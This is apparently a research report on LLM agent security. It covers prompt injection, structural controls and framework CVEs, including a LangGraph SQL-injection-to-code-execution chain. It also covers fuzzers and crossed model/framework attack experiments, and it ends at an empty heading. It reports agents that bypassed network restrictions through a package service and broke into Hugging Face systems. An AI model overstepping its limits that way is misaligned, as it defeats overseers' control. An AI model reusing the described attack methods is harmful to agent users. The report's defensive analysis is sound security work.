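# Security vulnerabilities in LLM agents that persist across models and frameworks, and structural controls against them

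## How an LLM agent acts on a computer and where attacks enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent combines an LLM with software that acts on the model's output by opening files, running programs, fetching web pages or sending messages. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Coding assistants that edit a software project fit this definition, as does OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant from November 2025 that can work with its user's files, email and calendar. The software around the model is called a harness, runtime or scaffold, among other names. This report uses "framework" for all of them.

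Agents raise a security problem because they read text that strangers can write and then act with their user's authority. Some attacks depend on how easily that text misleads the model. Others succeed with any model that requests the harmful action, because the framework neither checks the request nor limits its effects. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a user's instructions lead to a change on disk.

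### From a request to a file on disk

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a spreadsheet of sales figures and save the result as a report. The user specifies little beyond the task. The framework then builds the model's input text from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, whatever the agent has stored about the user, and the request itself.

The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. In Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation, a request to make a new file consists of the command `create`, a `path` and the `file_text` to write. The model has chosen the file's name, location and contents, but it has no authority over the computer, and nothing on the disk has changed yet.

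Next the framework parses the call, extracts the arguments and either carries out the operation or refuses. Whoever wrote or configured the framework determines which operations it refuses, and it checks a call only if a developer wrote code to do so. Anthropic advises developers to validate file paths and check permissions, but the sample handler in its documentation leaves each file operation blank for them to fill in.

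The framework writes the file through the operating system. While running, the framework is a process, which is a running program with its own memory and a user account, typically that of the person who started it. The process passes the path to the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call, which is a request for a kernel service. The kernel works out which file the path leads to, checks whether the account may write there, and then writes the data or returns an error. It applies the user's permissions without any information about whether the user, the framework or the model chose the path.

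The framework adds the call's result to the conversation record and sends the whole record back to the model, which may propose another call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the framework reaches a limit on steps. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers. Ordinarily, though, the call runs with the user's permissions, even if the user never saw the file path it contains.

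A path is the text the operating system uses to find a file, such as `reports/march.md`. It can include steps up to a parent directory, so a path that begins in one directory may lead out of it. An agent's workspace is the directory set aside for its work. A symbolic link is a file-system entry that redirects to another file or directory. A link inside the workspace can point outside it, and the path won't show this.

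Many agents also have a tool that passes text to a shell, which reads commands and starts other programs, or to an interpreter, which runs code in a language such as Python. Each program started this way is a new process and normally inherits the user's permissions. The framework receives a single tool call containing one string, but the commands or code in that string may read, change and send any number of files. A sandbox limits what such a process can access. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limit, so a correctly built sandbox still restricts the process when the framework mistakenly allows a harmful command.

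### Prompt injection

If the spreadsheet in the example came from a supplier, the supplier wrote part of what the model reads. The framework places the file's contents in the same record as the user's request, and one cell may contain an instruction to send another file to an outside address. Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the model follows an attacker's instructions.

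Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, classify such attacks by attacker. In direct prompt injection, the end user types the malicious instructions. In indirect prompt injection, they come from whoever owns or supplies the outside material that the agent processes. David C gives an example of indirect injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. Direct injection chiefly threatens services whose users have less authority than the agent, such as a support chatbot with access to internal records. On a personal computer, the user can already do most of what the agent can, so indirect injection is the greater worry.

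Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written application includes them in its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and supplying the user's text separately, so the database cannot parse that text as a command. This defence relies on a formal grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and natural language has none. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, and for that reason David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Developers do label the parts of a prompt as developer instructions, user text or tool output, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking from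 how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the problem a mathematical form. In the models they consider, one function turns every token into a vector regardless of its origin, so "write" yields the same vector in a developer's instructions and in a stranger's web page. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

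*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. It equals 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, so any overlap leaves some error. Two further steps complete the argument. Untrusted tokens feed into the same calculation that produces tool calls, and a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same content. The authors conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how somebody has encoded it.

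The theorem relies on an overlap that follows from shared vocabulary for the initial token vectors but is an assumption for the deeper internal states, which take context into account. It rules out a guarantee of zero errors but does not establish how often attacks succeed, and the error rate may be very small in practice. It also does not cover designs in which a policy engine outside the model authorises tool calls.

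### The attacker

From here on, the attacker is someone who can write content that the agent reads or plant files in its workspace, for instance by contributing to a software project that the user downloads. They have no account on the user's machine and have not tampered with the framework or operating system beforehand. They may know the framework's source code and default settings, as Pirch and colleagues also assume, and may have full influence over what the model proposes.

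The last assumption is deliberately severe. It means the security argument cannot rely on the model behaving well, so any protection must come from something else. It does not imply that injection always works. It also covers harmful proposals with other causes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, applies the same requirements whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, model error or a misaligned objective.

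### Model-level defences and structural controls

A model-level defence is meant to stop the model from proposing harmful actions. Examples include training the model to prioritise the user's instructions, writing warnings into the prompt, marking outside text as data, and filtering that text for suspicious content. A structural control is a restriction that software outside the model enforces regardless of what the model proposes. For example, a framework can refuse every write outside the workspace. If the check is correct, it blocks those writes whether or not the model has been hijacked.

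Some defences are hard to place in either category. A second LLM that reviews each tool call runs outside the first, but an attacker can write text aimed at the reviewer too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the reviewer as an unpredictable guard, and it belongs with the model-level defences.

The position paper accepts that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that structural controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. But it argues against using the model as the only barrier, because natural-language instructions are ambiguous and a small change in adversarial input can turn a refusal into compliance. It calls for a reference monitor, a component that checks every request against an explicit policy before the request takes effect. This requires what security engineers call complete mediation, meaning that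 no route to a protected resource may bypass the check.

A recent incident challenges that position. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards switched off, agents bypassed their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they could reach a shared package service that made outbound requests for them. The position paper therefore treats the incident as a failure of complete mediation, rather than as proof that capable models will escape any enclosure. This explains the incident well, but only after the event, and a defender has to find such indirect routes before an agent uses them.

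It is harder to decide how tight the restriction should be. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on an LLM, and cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the agent in the example from saving its report after opening the supplier's spreadsheet. A rule that permits writes only inside the workspace would let the agent save the report, but a hijacked model could still fill it with false figures, because the rule restricts where data goes and does not check whether it is true.

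### The agent as an operating system

Operating systems have long run programs on behalf of people whom their designers did not trust. Pirch and colleagues propose to secure agents in the same way, and map the parts of one onto the other:

| Agent | Operating system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Framework | Kernel | Mediates access to resources |
| Tools | System calls | Interface to privileged functions |
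| Model's context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk | Persistent storage |

The first entry is unusual because it puts the model in the role of the user. An operating system must stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email, so a framework should stay secure when a web page misleads its model. In this analogy, telling the model to "be careful" in a prompt is roughly equivalent to a workplace policy that asks staff not to open attachments.

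Current agents lack some of the protections that operating systems provide. Hardware protects a kernel from the programs above it, but in many agents of the OpenClaw type, the framework's core, tools, memory management and file access all run at one level of trust. A tool call that can overwrite the framework's own code is therefore like a user who can rewrite the kernel. Operating systems also keep the memory of separate processes apart, whereas the output of every tool an agent calls goes into a single context, where it can influence the next call. None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested withstood all of their attacks. They excluded coding agents because those run in more tightly controlled environments, so their findings about missing protections do not automatically apply to coding agents.

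The framework also differs in being an ordinary process that runs on a real kernel. This helps the defender, because the kernel can enforce limits that the framework fails to enforce.

### Naming the flaws

Two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, provide standard terms for such failures. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), launched in 1999, gives an identifier to each publicly known flaw in a specific product. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw alone had more than 100 CVE entries by late April 2026, five of them critical. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. For example, CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a faulty check accepts a path that leads outside the permitted directory, and many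 CVE entries can be instances of it.

In April 2026 MITRE published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses in its catalogue. Four are specific to AI. The other thirteen, including path traversal, command injection, code injection and missing authorisation, occur in all kinds of software. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such common weaknesses.

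*CWE-1427*, MITRE's entry for prompt injection, states that the consequences depend entirely on the system around the model. The same injected sentence might produce an offensive reply in a chatbot but run an attacker's code in a system that passes the model's output to an interpreter. The entry also warns that indirect injection may have a different weakness as its root cause. This matters for repairing an agent, because a missing check on a file path or command is usually the part a developer can fix permanently.

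Researchers have studied how agents act less than what the model takes in. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt mainly with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection. Four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with flaws in how agents act, such as tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. The review probably undercounts work on actions because it classified each paper by its primary vulnerability, and a study of a prompt injection that ends in a file write could fit either category. But the gap is too wide for classification alone to explain.

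## Listing the operations an attacker could reach

A structural control restricts a particular operation, so whoever secures an agent must first know which operations it can perform. Six matter most: opening a file at a given path, running a shell command, evaluating code, requesting a URL, querying a database and deserialising an object. Deserialisation turns stored bytes back into objects in a program's memory. It is dangerous when the bytes can specify the type of object to create or the function to call, because whoever wrote the bytes then controls what the program does. Requesting a URL is dangerous when an attacker can make the agent contact an internal service that outsiders cannot reach. This is called server-side request forgery.

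### Making the inventory

A log of one request from the running agent to its model is a better starting point than the documentation because it contains the actual list of tools, including any enabled by default. For each tool, the reviewer lists the parameters that the model fills, leaving out any that the developer fixed in code. The reviewer then follows each listed parameter through the code until it reaches one of the six operations.

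A tool's name is a poor guide to the operations an attacker could reach through it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular open-source agent with a tool for searching documents subject to a permission check. Under one condition, the tool passed part of the search text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The developer had trusted the model's output and added no check on it. An inventory should therefore list this search tool under evaluated code.

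The next step is to mark which operations untrusted text can influence. A single document from a stranger can affect every parameter the model fills afterwards, so the safe default is to mark every operation. The potential harm depends on what each parameter accepts. If the framework checks a value against a fixed list of currency codes, an attacker can make the agent look up the wrong currency but cannot inject a command.

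Some operations involve no tool call at all. Frameworks restore saved sessions, parse attachments and answer requests on network ports, and these belong in the inventory too. Here is how it might look for a version of the sales agent with five tools:

| Tool | Model fills | Operation reached | What untrusted text can influence | Check to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_document` | `path` | Opens and parses a file | The path, through the model; the contents, directly | Path stays in the workspace; parser has current patches |
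| `save_report` | `path`, `text` | Writes a file | Both parameters | Path stays in the workspace |
| `query_sales` | `region`, `sort_column` | Queries a database | Both parameters | Region goes in as a bound value; column is on an allowlist |
| `get_exchange_rate` | `currency` | Requests a URL on a fixed host | The currency code | Code is on an allowlist |
| `run_analysis` | `code` | Runs Python | Everything the code does | Sandbox around the process |
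| None (resuming a session) | Nothing | Deserialises saved state | Any earlier text in the saved state | Loader accepts plain data only |

If `run_analysis` executes code with the user's permissions, that code can write files that `save_report` blocks and contact hosts that `get_exchange_rate` never contacts. Tightening the path check in `save_report` therefore achieves little until somebody confines or removes `run_analysis`. The column name in the database row is a less obvious risk. Parameterised queries protect the region, which is a value, but SQL databases do not accept a column name as a bound value, so developers tend to paste it into the query text.

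### Which weaknesses recur

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that mention LLM-related terms. GitHub, the code-hosting service, published them in its advisory database between January 2025 and January 2026. They carry 99 different weakness types from MITRE's catalogue, and these ten are the most common:

| Weakness | Count |
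|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
| Command injection (general) | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 22 |
| Command injection (operating system) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (attacker's script runs in a web page) | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |
| Regular expressions that take too long to evaluate | 14 |
| Resource allocation without limits | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 |
| SQL injection | 11 |

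Five of the six operations in the inventory appear here, all except the URL. Shifat and colleagues conclude that the pattern matches conventional software and find no evidence of a new class of coding error specific to LLMs. Defenders can still use the known repairs for these errors.

The conclusion depends partly on the labels. The weakness types in advisories come from a catalogue with very few entries specific to AI, so familiar types were always likely to dominate. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories about packages unrelated to LLMs. To see what the labels leave out, Shifat and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the remaining packages and classified them by hand, using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Injection and deserialisation were still the most common coding errors. But 37 of the 100 advisories involved more than one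 LLM risk, and seven combined prompt injection, unchecked model output and excessive permissions. In one of these seven, an attacker's text influenced a tool's arguments, which reached a command because the software didn't check them.

The annotators assigned prompt injection to only 18 of the 100 flaws. The most common label, with 44, was supply-chain risk, meaning weaknesses in the packages and services that an application builds on. An inventory that follows only what the model reads would therefore miss many of these flaws. Defenders also cannot filter the database for flaws that involve a model, because advisories have no field for it. About one in five advisories had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

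Counts for single products are harder to interpret. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw received more than 100 CVE entries within about six months of its release, 41 of them high severity. It was among the most popular projects on GitHub, and popular software attracts people who look for flaws. The total shows that an agent of this kind needs frequent patching, but OpenClaw may be no less secure than a rival that nobody has examined.

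Tools from outside suppliers have similar problems. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate programs, called servers, offer tools to an agent. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports 253 verified vulnerabilities across 118 such servers. Each server an agent connects to adds third-party code to the inventory.

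### Flaws in the frameworks themselves

A flaw in a shared framework can affect many agents at once, whatever tools their developers chose. Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven such flaws at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. They affected LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) lists the types as insecure deserialisation, server-side request forgery, path traversal and use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

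Tal gave larger totals of 21 reported findings and 12 CVE identifiers in *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, a Claroty podcast episode from after the conference. These totals cover a wider project that included Cloudflare's system for running agent-written code. He said most of the flaws were simple to fix because the developers had left out a check or made a wrong calculation.

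*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) explains three of the flaws. LangGraph saves an agent's state after each step so that the agent can resume later, and applications can search this history with a filter. The version that stores state in SQLite, a small database, inserted the filter's field names directly into the SQL query. An attacker who controlled those names could make the query return a made-up record. LangGraph then deserialised that record with a loader that called whichever Python function the record specified, so the attacker could run code on the server. The version for Redis, another database, had the same injection flaw.

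Keeping field names out of the query text, or accepting only known ones, fixes the injection. Restricting which types and functions stored data may name fixes the loader. LangChain, the company that maintains LangGraph, fixed the SQLite injection in December 2025, which broke the chain, and released fixes for the Redis and loader flaws by March 2026. The attack worked only if a team hosted LangGraph itself with the SQLite store and let users supply the filter. It did not require misleading a model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

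In other cases the model's output carried the attack. Tal told Claroty about a LangChain flaw in which the attacker only needed the agent to make a tool call with innocent-looking arguments. LangChain saved the call in the agent's memory, and when it loaded the call again, it created an object of a type the attacker had chosen. A filter for malicious instructions has little to catch in such a request. *The Runtime Is the Bug* reports that in Microsoft Agent Framework, one user's injected text could plant harmful data in a saved session, and the data ran as code when a different user rewound that session. It also describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, an earlier Microsoft toolkit. One allowed file writes to unintended places, and the other allowed code evaluation.

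Check Point sells security products for agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The LangGraph findings hardly depend on its account, since LangChain patched all three flaws and other researchers found two of them independently. The Google and Microsoft findings have less public documentation because neither received a CVE identifier. Microsoft paid a bounty and hardened its framework, but did not assign one because the product was not yet generally available.

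### Automating the search

Tracing parameters by hand is slow, and large agents have many of them. Source-to-sink analysis automates the work. A source is a point where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is an operation that is dangerous if that data reaches it unchecked. The analyst lists the sinks, such as `eval` or the function that runs a shell command, and the software searches the code for routes from a source to a sink.

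*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) introduced LLMSmith, an early tool of this kind for LLM software. LLMSmith is a static analyser, which means it reads code without running it. It looks for chains of function calls that lead from the functions a framework offers developers to a sink. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports its first results as 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable.

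Static analysis suits agents badly because an agent looks up a tool by the name in the model's reply and runs whatever it finds. The code contains one general instruction to run a tool, without stating which one, so an analyser has to infer the connection. Liu and colleagues say that LLMSmith therefore reports many routes that do not exist and misses some that do.

Their own tool, AgentFuzz, uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. Ordinary fuzzers alter bytes at random, but random changes to a prompt rarely make an agent choose a different tool, so AgentFuzz uses an LLM to write prompts. It first extracts call chains that end at a sink. It then gives the LLM the class and method names along each chain, and the LLM writes a prompt likely to invoke the feature that chain belongs to. After each run, AgentFuzz scores the prompt by how close execution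 came to the sink and how well the prompt's meaning fits the feature. It then revises the most promising prompts, changing either the task, so that the agent picks the right tool, or the text that becomes the tool's argument, so that the argument passes conditions in the code. A procedure called an oracle decides whether each attack trial succeeded by checking whether the input triggered the flaw.

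AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all exploitable, in 14 of 20 widely used open-source agents with web interfaces. By publication, 23 of them had CVE identifiers. The paper reports that AgentFuzz's precision, the share of reports that are real, was 33 times LLMSmith's, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's reports on these agents were correct. Precision doesn't account for flaws that both tools missed, so a clean result from a fuzzer is weak evidence of safety. AgentFuzz also assumes an attacker who types prompts to the agent. An attacker who can only plant a document must first get the model to follow it, although the missing check at the end of the chain is the same.

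Later tools extend both approaches. *TaintP2X*, a source-to-sink analyser by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), searched 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. AgentDoS, the fuzzer in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looks for prompts that make an agent use up memory, processing time or other resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents. Such flaws are easy to leave out of a list of dangerous functions, because each call may be harmless on its own and do damage only when repeated.

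### What an inventory misses

An inventory can go out of date because OpenClaw and similar agents can gain abilities later through skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task and may include programs. Pirch and colleagues note that marketplaces offer over a million skills, and that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. The agent can also install skills itself or modify its own code. Reading a skill does not reliably show which tools the agent will use, because the model chooses them at run time and may choose differently for another task. A practical answer is to have the framework refuse any tool that is not on the current list, and to redo the list whenever someone adds a skill, connects a server or updates a package.

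Harmless-looking tools can also do more than their callers intend. CrewAI's developers used a library function to extract text from PDF files. Tal told Claroty that this function also parsed images and fonts and decompressed data, using an old parser with exploitable flaws. An attacker only needed to get the agent to read a document. The trace has to continue into third-party libraries, at least those that parse files from strangers, because someone who stopped at "extracts text" would have listed this tool among the safest.

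Other operations do not appear in the tool list. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) describes a development assistant in Google's kit that could lead to code execution. Its network interface required no login by default and did not appear in the kit's listing of applications, yet a standard deployment command published it to the cloud. Scanning the deployed machine's open ports and web addresses can reveal such an interface when a review of the tools would not. Check Point also warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, and advises putting a gateway that requires a login in front of it.

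Checking each row separately misses flaws that involve two tools. If `read_document` returns a file name that `run_analysis` later inserts into a command, each tool may look safe alone even though the pair is exploitable. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) fuzzes multi-tool workflows to find such flaws. A reviewer can look for them by hand by treating every tool's output as a new source and checking which other parameters it can reach.

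Even a complete list of components will not reveal every known flaw in them. Tal said that Cloudflare rated two of Check Point's findings critical and fixed them but published no CVE entry or advisory, even though other people can download and host the affected software. Scanners that check installed versions against public databases would therefore have missed the flaws, and anyone who had kept the January version would have had to learn about them from the news.

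## Testing whether an attack survives a change of model or framework

A successful attack on an agent does not by itself show which part failed. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the model may have been easy to mislead, the framework may have presented the stranger's text as an instruction, or the mail tool may accept any recipient. Replacing one part at a time and repeating the attack can distinguish between these explanations.

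### The crossed experiment

A crossed experiment runs the same attack on every combination of several models and several frameworks, keeping the tools, permissions, user's task and attacker's text the same. The attack depends on the model if its success rate changes with the model in every framework, and on the framework if the rate changes with the framework for every model. Often the two interact, so that an attack fails against a model in one framework but succeeds against the same model in another. In that case, no single ranking of models or frameworks is reliable.

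It is hard to change only the framework, because each one has its own model instructions, tool descriptions and step limits. *EVOMAL* (2026) comes close, testing an attack in which planted skills influence the new skills that a coding agent writes for itself. The attack still worked when the researchers moved it to two production agents, OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same planted skills, sandbox and 153 tasks. They changed only the turn limit, because one model needed up to 50 turns to finish its work inside Claude Code.

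The experiment also needs reruns in which nothing changes, since a model can respond differently to identical input. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measured this variation on ordinary coding tasks. On its harder task set, changing the framework altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same framework. Some pairings of model and framework did differ in their pass rates, but which framework did better depended on the model. These tasks involved no attacks, but attack trials vary randomly too, and a tester who runs each combination once may mistake that variation for a difference between frameworks.

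### Attempt and effect

It helps to split the chance of harm in two. For a single exposure, meaning one occasion on which the agent reads the attacker's text,

*P*(harm) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(effect | attempt)

The chance of harm is the chance that the agent attempts the harmful action multiplied by the chance that the attempt takes effect. Suppose a hijacked agent tries to email a spreadsheet to an outsider in 20% of exposures, and the mail tool accepts any recipient. The chance of harm is then 20%. A more resistant model might lower it to 1%. An allowlist of recipients would lower it to zero for every address not on the list, with either model.

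The model and the framework both affect the first factor. The framework supplies the standing instructions, controls how outside text appears to the model, and may pause before a command runs. Once the model has made the call, the result depends on structure, meaning the framework's checks, the tool's code and the permissions of the process.

The model still matters at that point. A malformed call may fail for reasons unrelated to security, and an agent whose call is refused may try another route, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet through a package service. A defender should therefore estimate the second factor for every call a model could make, including those it would try only after a refusal.

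A tester can measure the second factor without a model by having a script make the harmful call. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 44 known vulnerabilities from twelve families of web applications. They built agent interfaces for each application based on its legitimate uses, without looking at the vulnerabilities. They then attacked each application directly, with a script using the new interface, and with an agent using the same interface. The agent had five tries at each attack request, and the attack counted as successful if any try worked.

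With the reference interface, the script succeeded on 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code succeeded on the same 40. The other four attacks failed because the interface lacked an operation or argument they needed. In one of the 40, the attacker asked only to submit a refund, but the agent also looked up the order and started the return that the application required first.

Replacing Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex or xAI's Grok Build changed the share of successful attacks by at most 4.5 percentage points, or two vulnerabilities. Grok Build missed two because it made malformed calls or gave up, and it also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Changing the interface had a much larger effect:

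| Interface | Attacks that still worked (of 44) | Legitimate workflows supported (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| One tool for each documented operation | 42 | 46 |
| One tool for each business workflow | 40 | 42 |
| A single tool that accepts a written query | 17 | 23 |

Much of the protection in the last row comes from removing functions. To allow for this, the researchers also looked at only the 21 workflows that all three interfaces support, which correspond to 17 vulnerabilities. Of the 17 attacks, 16, 15 and 9 succeeded on the respective interfaces, with the query interface allowing the fewest. Its server-side planner converted each query into values of fixed types, and in six of the eight attacks that failed, the attacker's input was lost in the conversion. Restricting what an argument can contain therefore gave some protection even where the legitimate function remained.

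In this experiment the attacker was the agent's own user, so nobody had to plant text to mislead the model. The results are therefore weak evidence about indirect prompt injection, though they are strong evidence about whether calls take effect. The three agents also differed in both model and framework, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the two.

### Attacks that persisted

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an early comparison of frameworks in May 2025. It built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen, with identical instructions, models and tools, and ran nine attack scenarios on both versions, including theft of cloud credentials and access to other users' records. Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic" and came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. It gave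 no success rates. It also claimed that the risks are not specific to any model, but the experiment cannot support this because it did not compare models.

One of the nine scenarios is a particularly clear case of a structural flaw. The assistant had a tool that looked up transactions by identifier without checking whether they belonged to the person asking. An attacker needed only to supply the identifier of someone else's transaction. A model has little reason to refuse such a request, because it looks like any other. For this scenario Unit 42 recommended only testing the tool for vulnerabilities, while its recommendations for the other eight included stricter prompts and content filters. The fix is an ownership check in the tool or the database behind it.

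Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on four frameworks with a single model, Qwen3.5-122B, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product that runs OpenClaw inside a container. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite, and seven against Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, so its count is low partly because it has fewer features.

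OpenClaw and NemoClaw are useful to compare because both run the same agent. NemoClaw's container and its restrictions stopped five attacks: overwriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, listing environment variables, collecting stored credentials and fetching an arbitrary web address. They did not stop one user from reading another's data, because the container surrounds the whole agent and does not separate its users. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the researchers used a different messaging service with each.

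They then repeated the attacks on two of the frameworks with three other models. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

| Framework | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronClaw | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| OpenClaw | 16 | 9 | 11 | 5 |

On IronClaw, the results barely depended on the model. Six attacks worked with all four models, and five failed with all four. The exception was an attempt to read another user's secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused until the researchers added a simple injection, while GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret but returned it redacted.

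On OpenClaw, the model mattered a lot. Only three attacks worked with every model: stealing another user's data, reading a file that belonged to another skill, and evading the security audit. The researchers had a limited budget and did not adapt their prompts to the new models on OpenClaw, so the lower counts may exaggerate how well those models resist. Even so, the figure of 16 is for OpenClaw with one cooperative model. GPT-5.5 blocked eleven of the attacks, but the missing checks were still missing, so a user who switched back to Qwen would be exposed again.

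### Attacks that depended on the model

The largest experiment to cross models with frameworks is in Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They tested 18 models in 12 set-ups (eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's API without a framework) and ran 45 attack scenarios on each combination. In every trial, the user asked for something harmless while a malicious MCP server offered tools with hidden instructions, usually in the tools' descriptions. A second, legitimate server provided tools for reading files and sending web requests, and the workspace contained a planted secret.

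The attacks' success rate varied far more between models than between frameworks. Across models, it ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465 trials) to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Across eleven of the twelve set-ups, it ranged from 16.6% to 34.4%, and nine of those were between 23.4% and 26.1%.

The remaining framework, AG2, had a rate of 4.6%. Models running in AG2 still proposed the harmful calls, but the framework rarely completed them, and the researchers' test server never received any data from it. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute this to how AG2 connects tools to the model and warn against treating it as a hardened framework. Pydantic AI's rate of 16.6% was also due to an incidental feature. It does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name, which stopped 14 of the scenarios before the model received anything.

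Across the nine closely grouped set-ups, the averages were similar, but the success rate for a single model varied by a median of 10.2 points, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. A team that has already chosen its model should therefore test it in the framework it plans to use, because the framework's average over 18 models may be far from that model's result.

Two features of the experiment made the choice of model likely to affect the results more than the choice of framework. First, the models ranged from weak to strong, but the frameworks varied less because none deliberately checked tool descriptions and any protection they gave was accidental. Including a framework that refused requests to unlisted hosts would have widened the range. Second, a trial could count as a success once the framework carried out a call containing the attacker's address, even if the secret was never sent.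 The test server received the secret in only 12.1% of the successful trials, and in about half of the successful trials the call went to a dummy tool that recorded it and sent nothing.

A model's performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex framework. Both passed 97.2% of the tasks that measured ability, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points. The benchmark also found that the framework affected safety more for strong models than for weak ones.

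In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude most firmly that the model affects an attack's success more than the framework does. Their system hides malicious code in a software project where a coding agent is likely to run it, and revises the disguise until the target agent misses it. They collected 384 poisoned projects that had succeeded against one of four agents and replayed them on other combinations of model and framework. Changing the model within a fixed framework moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the framework around a fixed model moved it by at most 9.1. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest attack success rate in all four frameworks, between 27.6% and 29.4%.

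The replays probably overstate the resistance of the models that did well, because most of the disguises had been tuned against a different agent. When the system could revise its disguises against each agent directly, it found a working attack in 64.7% of cases for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and in 73% to 75% for the other three agents. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the direct attacks allowed several tries per project, but much of a model's advantage seems to disappear when the attacker can tune the disguises against it.

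### When only the framework changes

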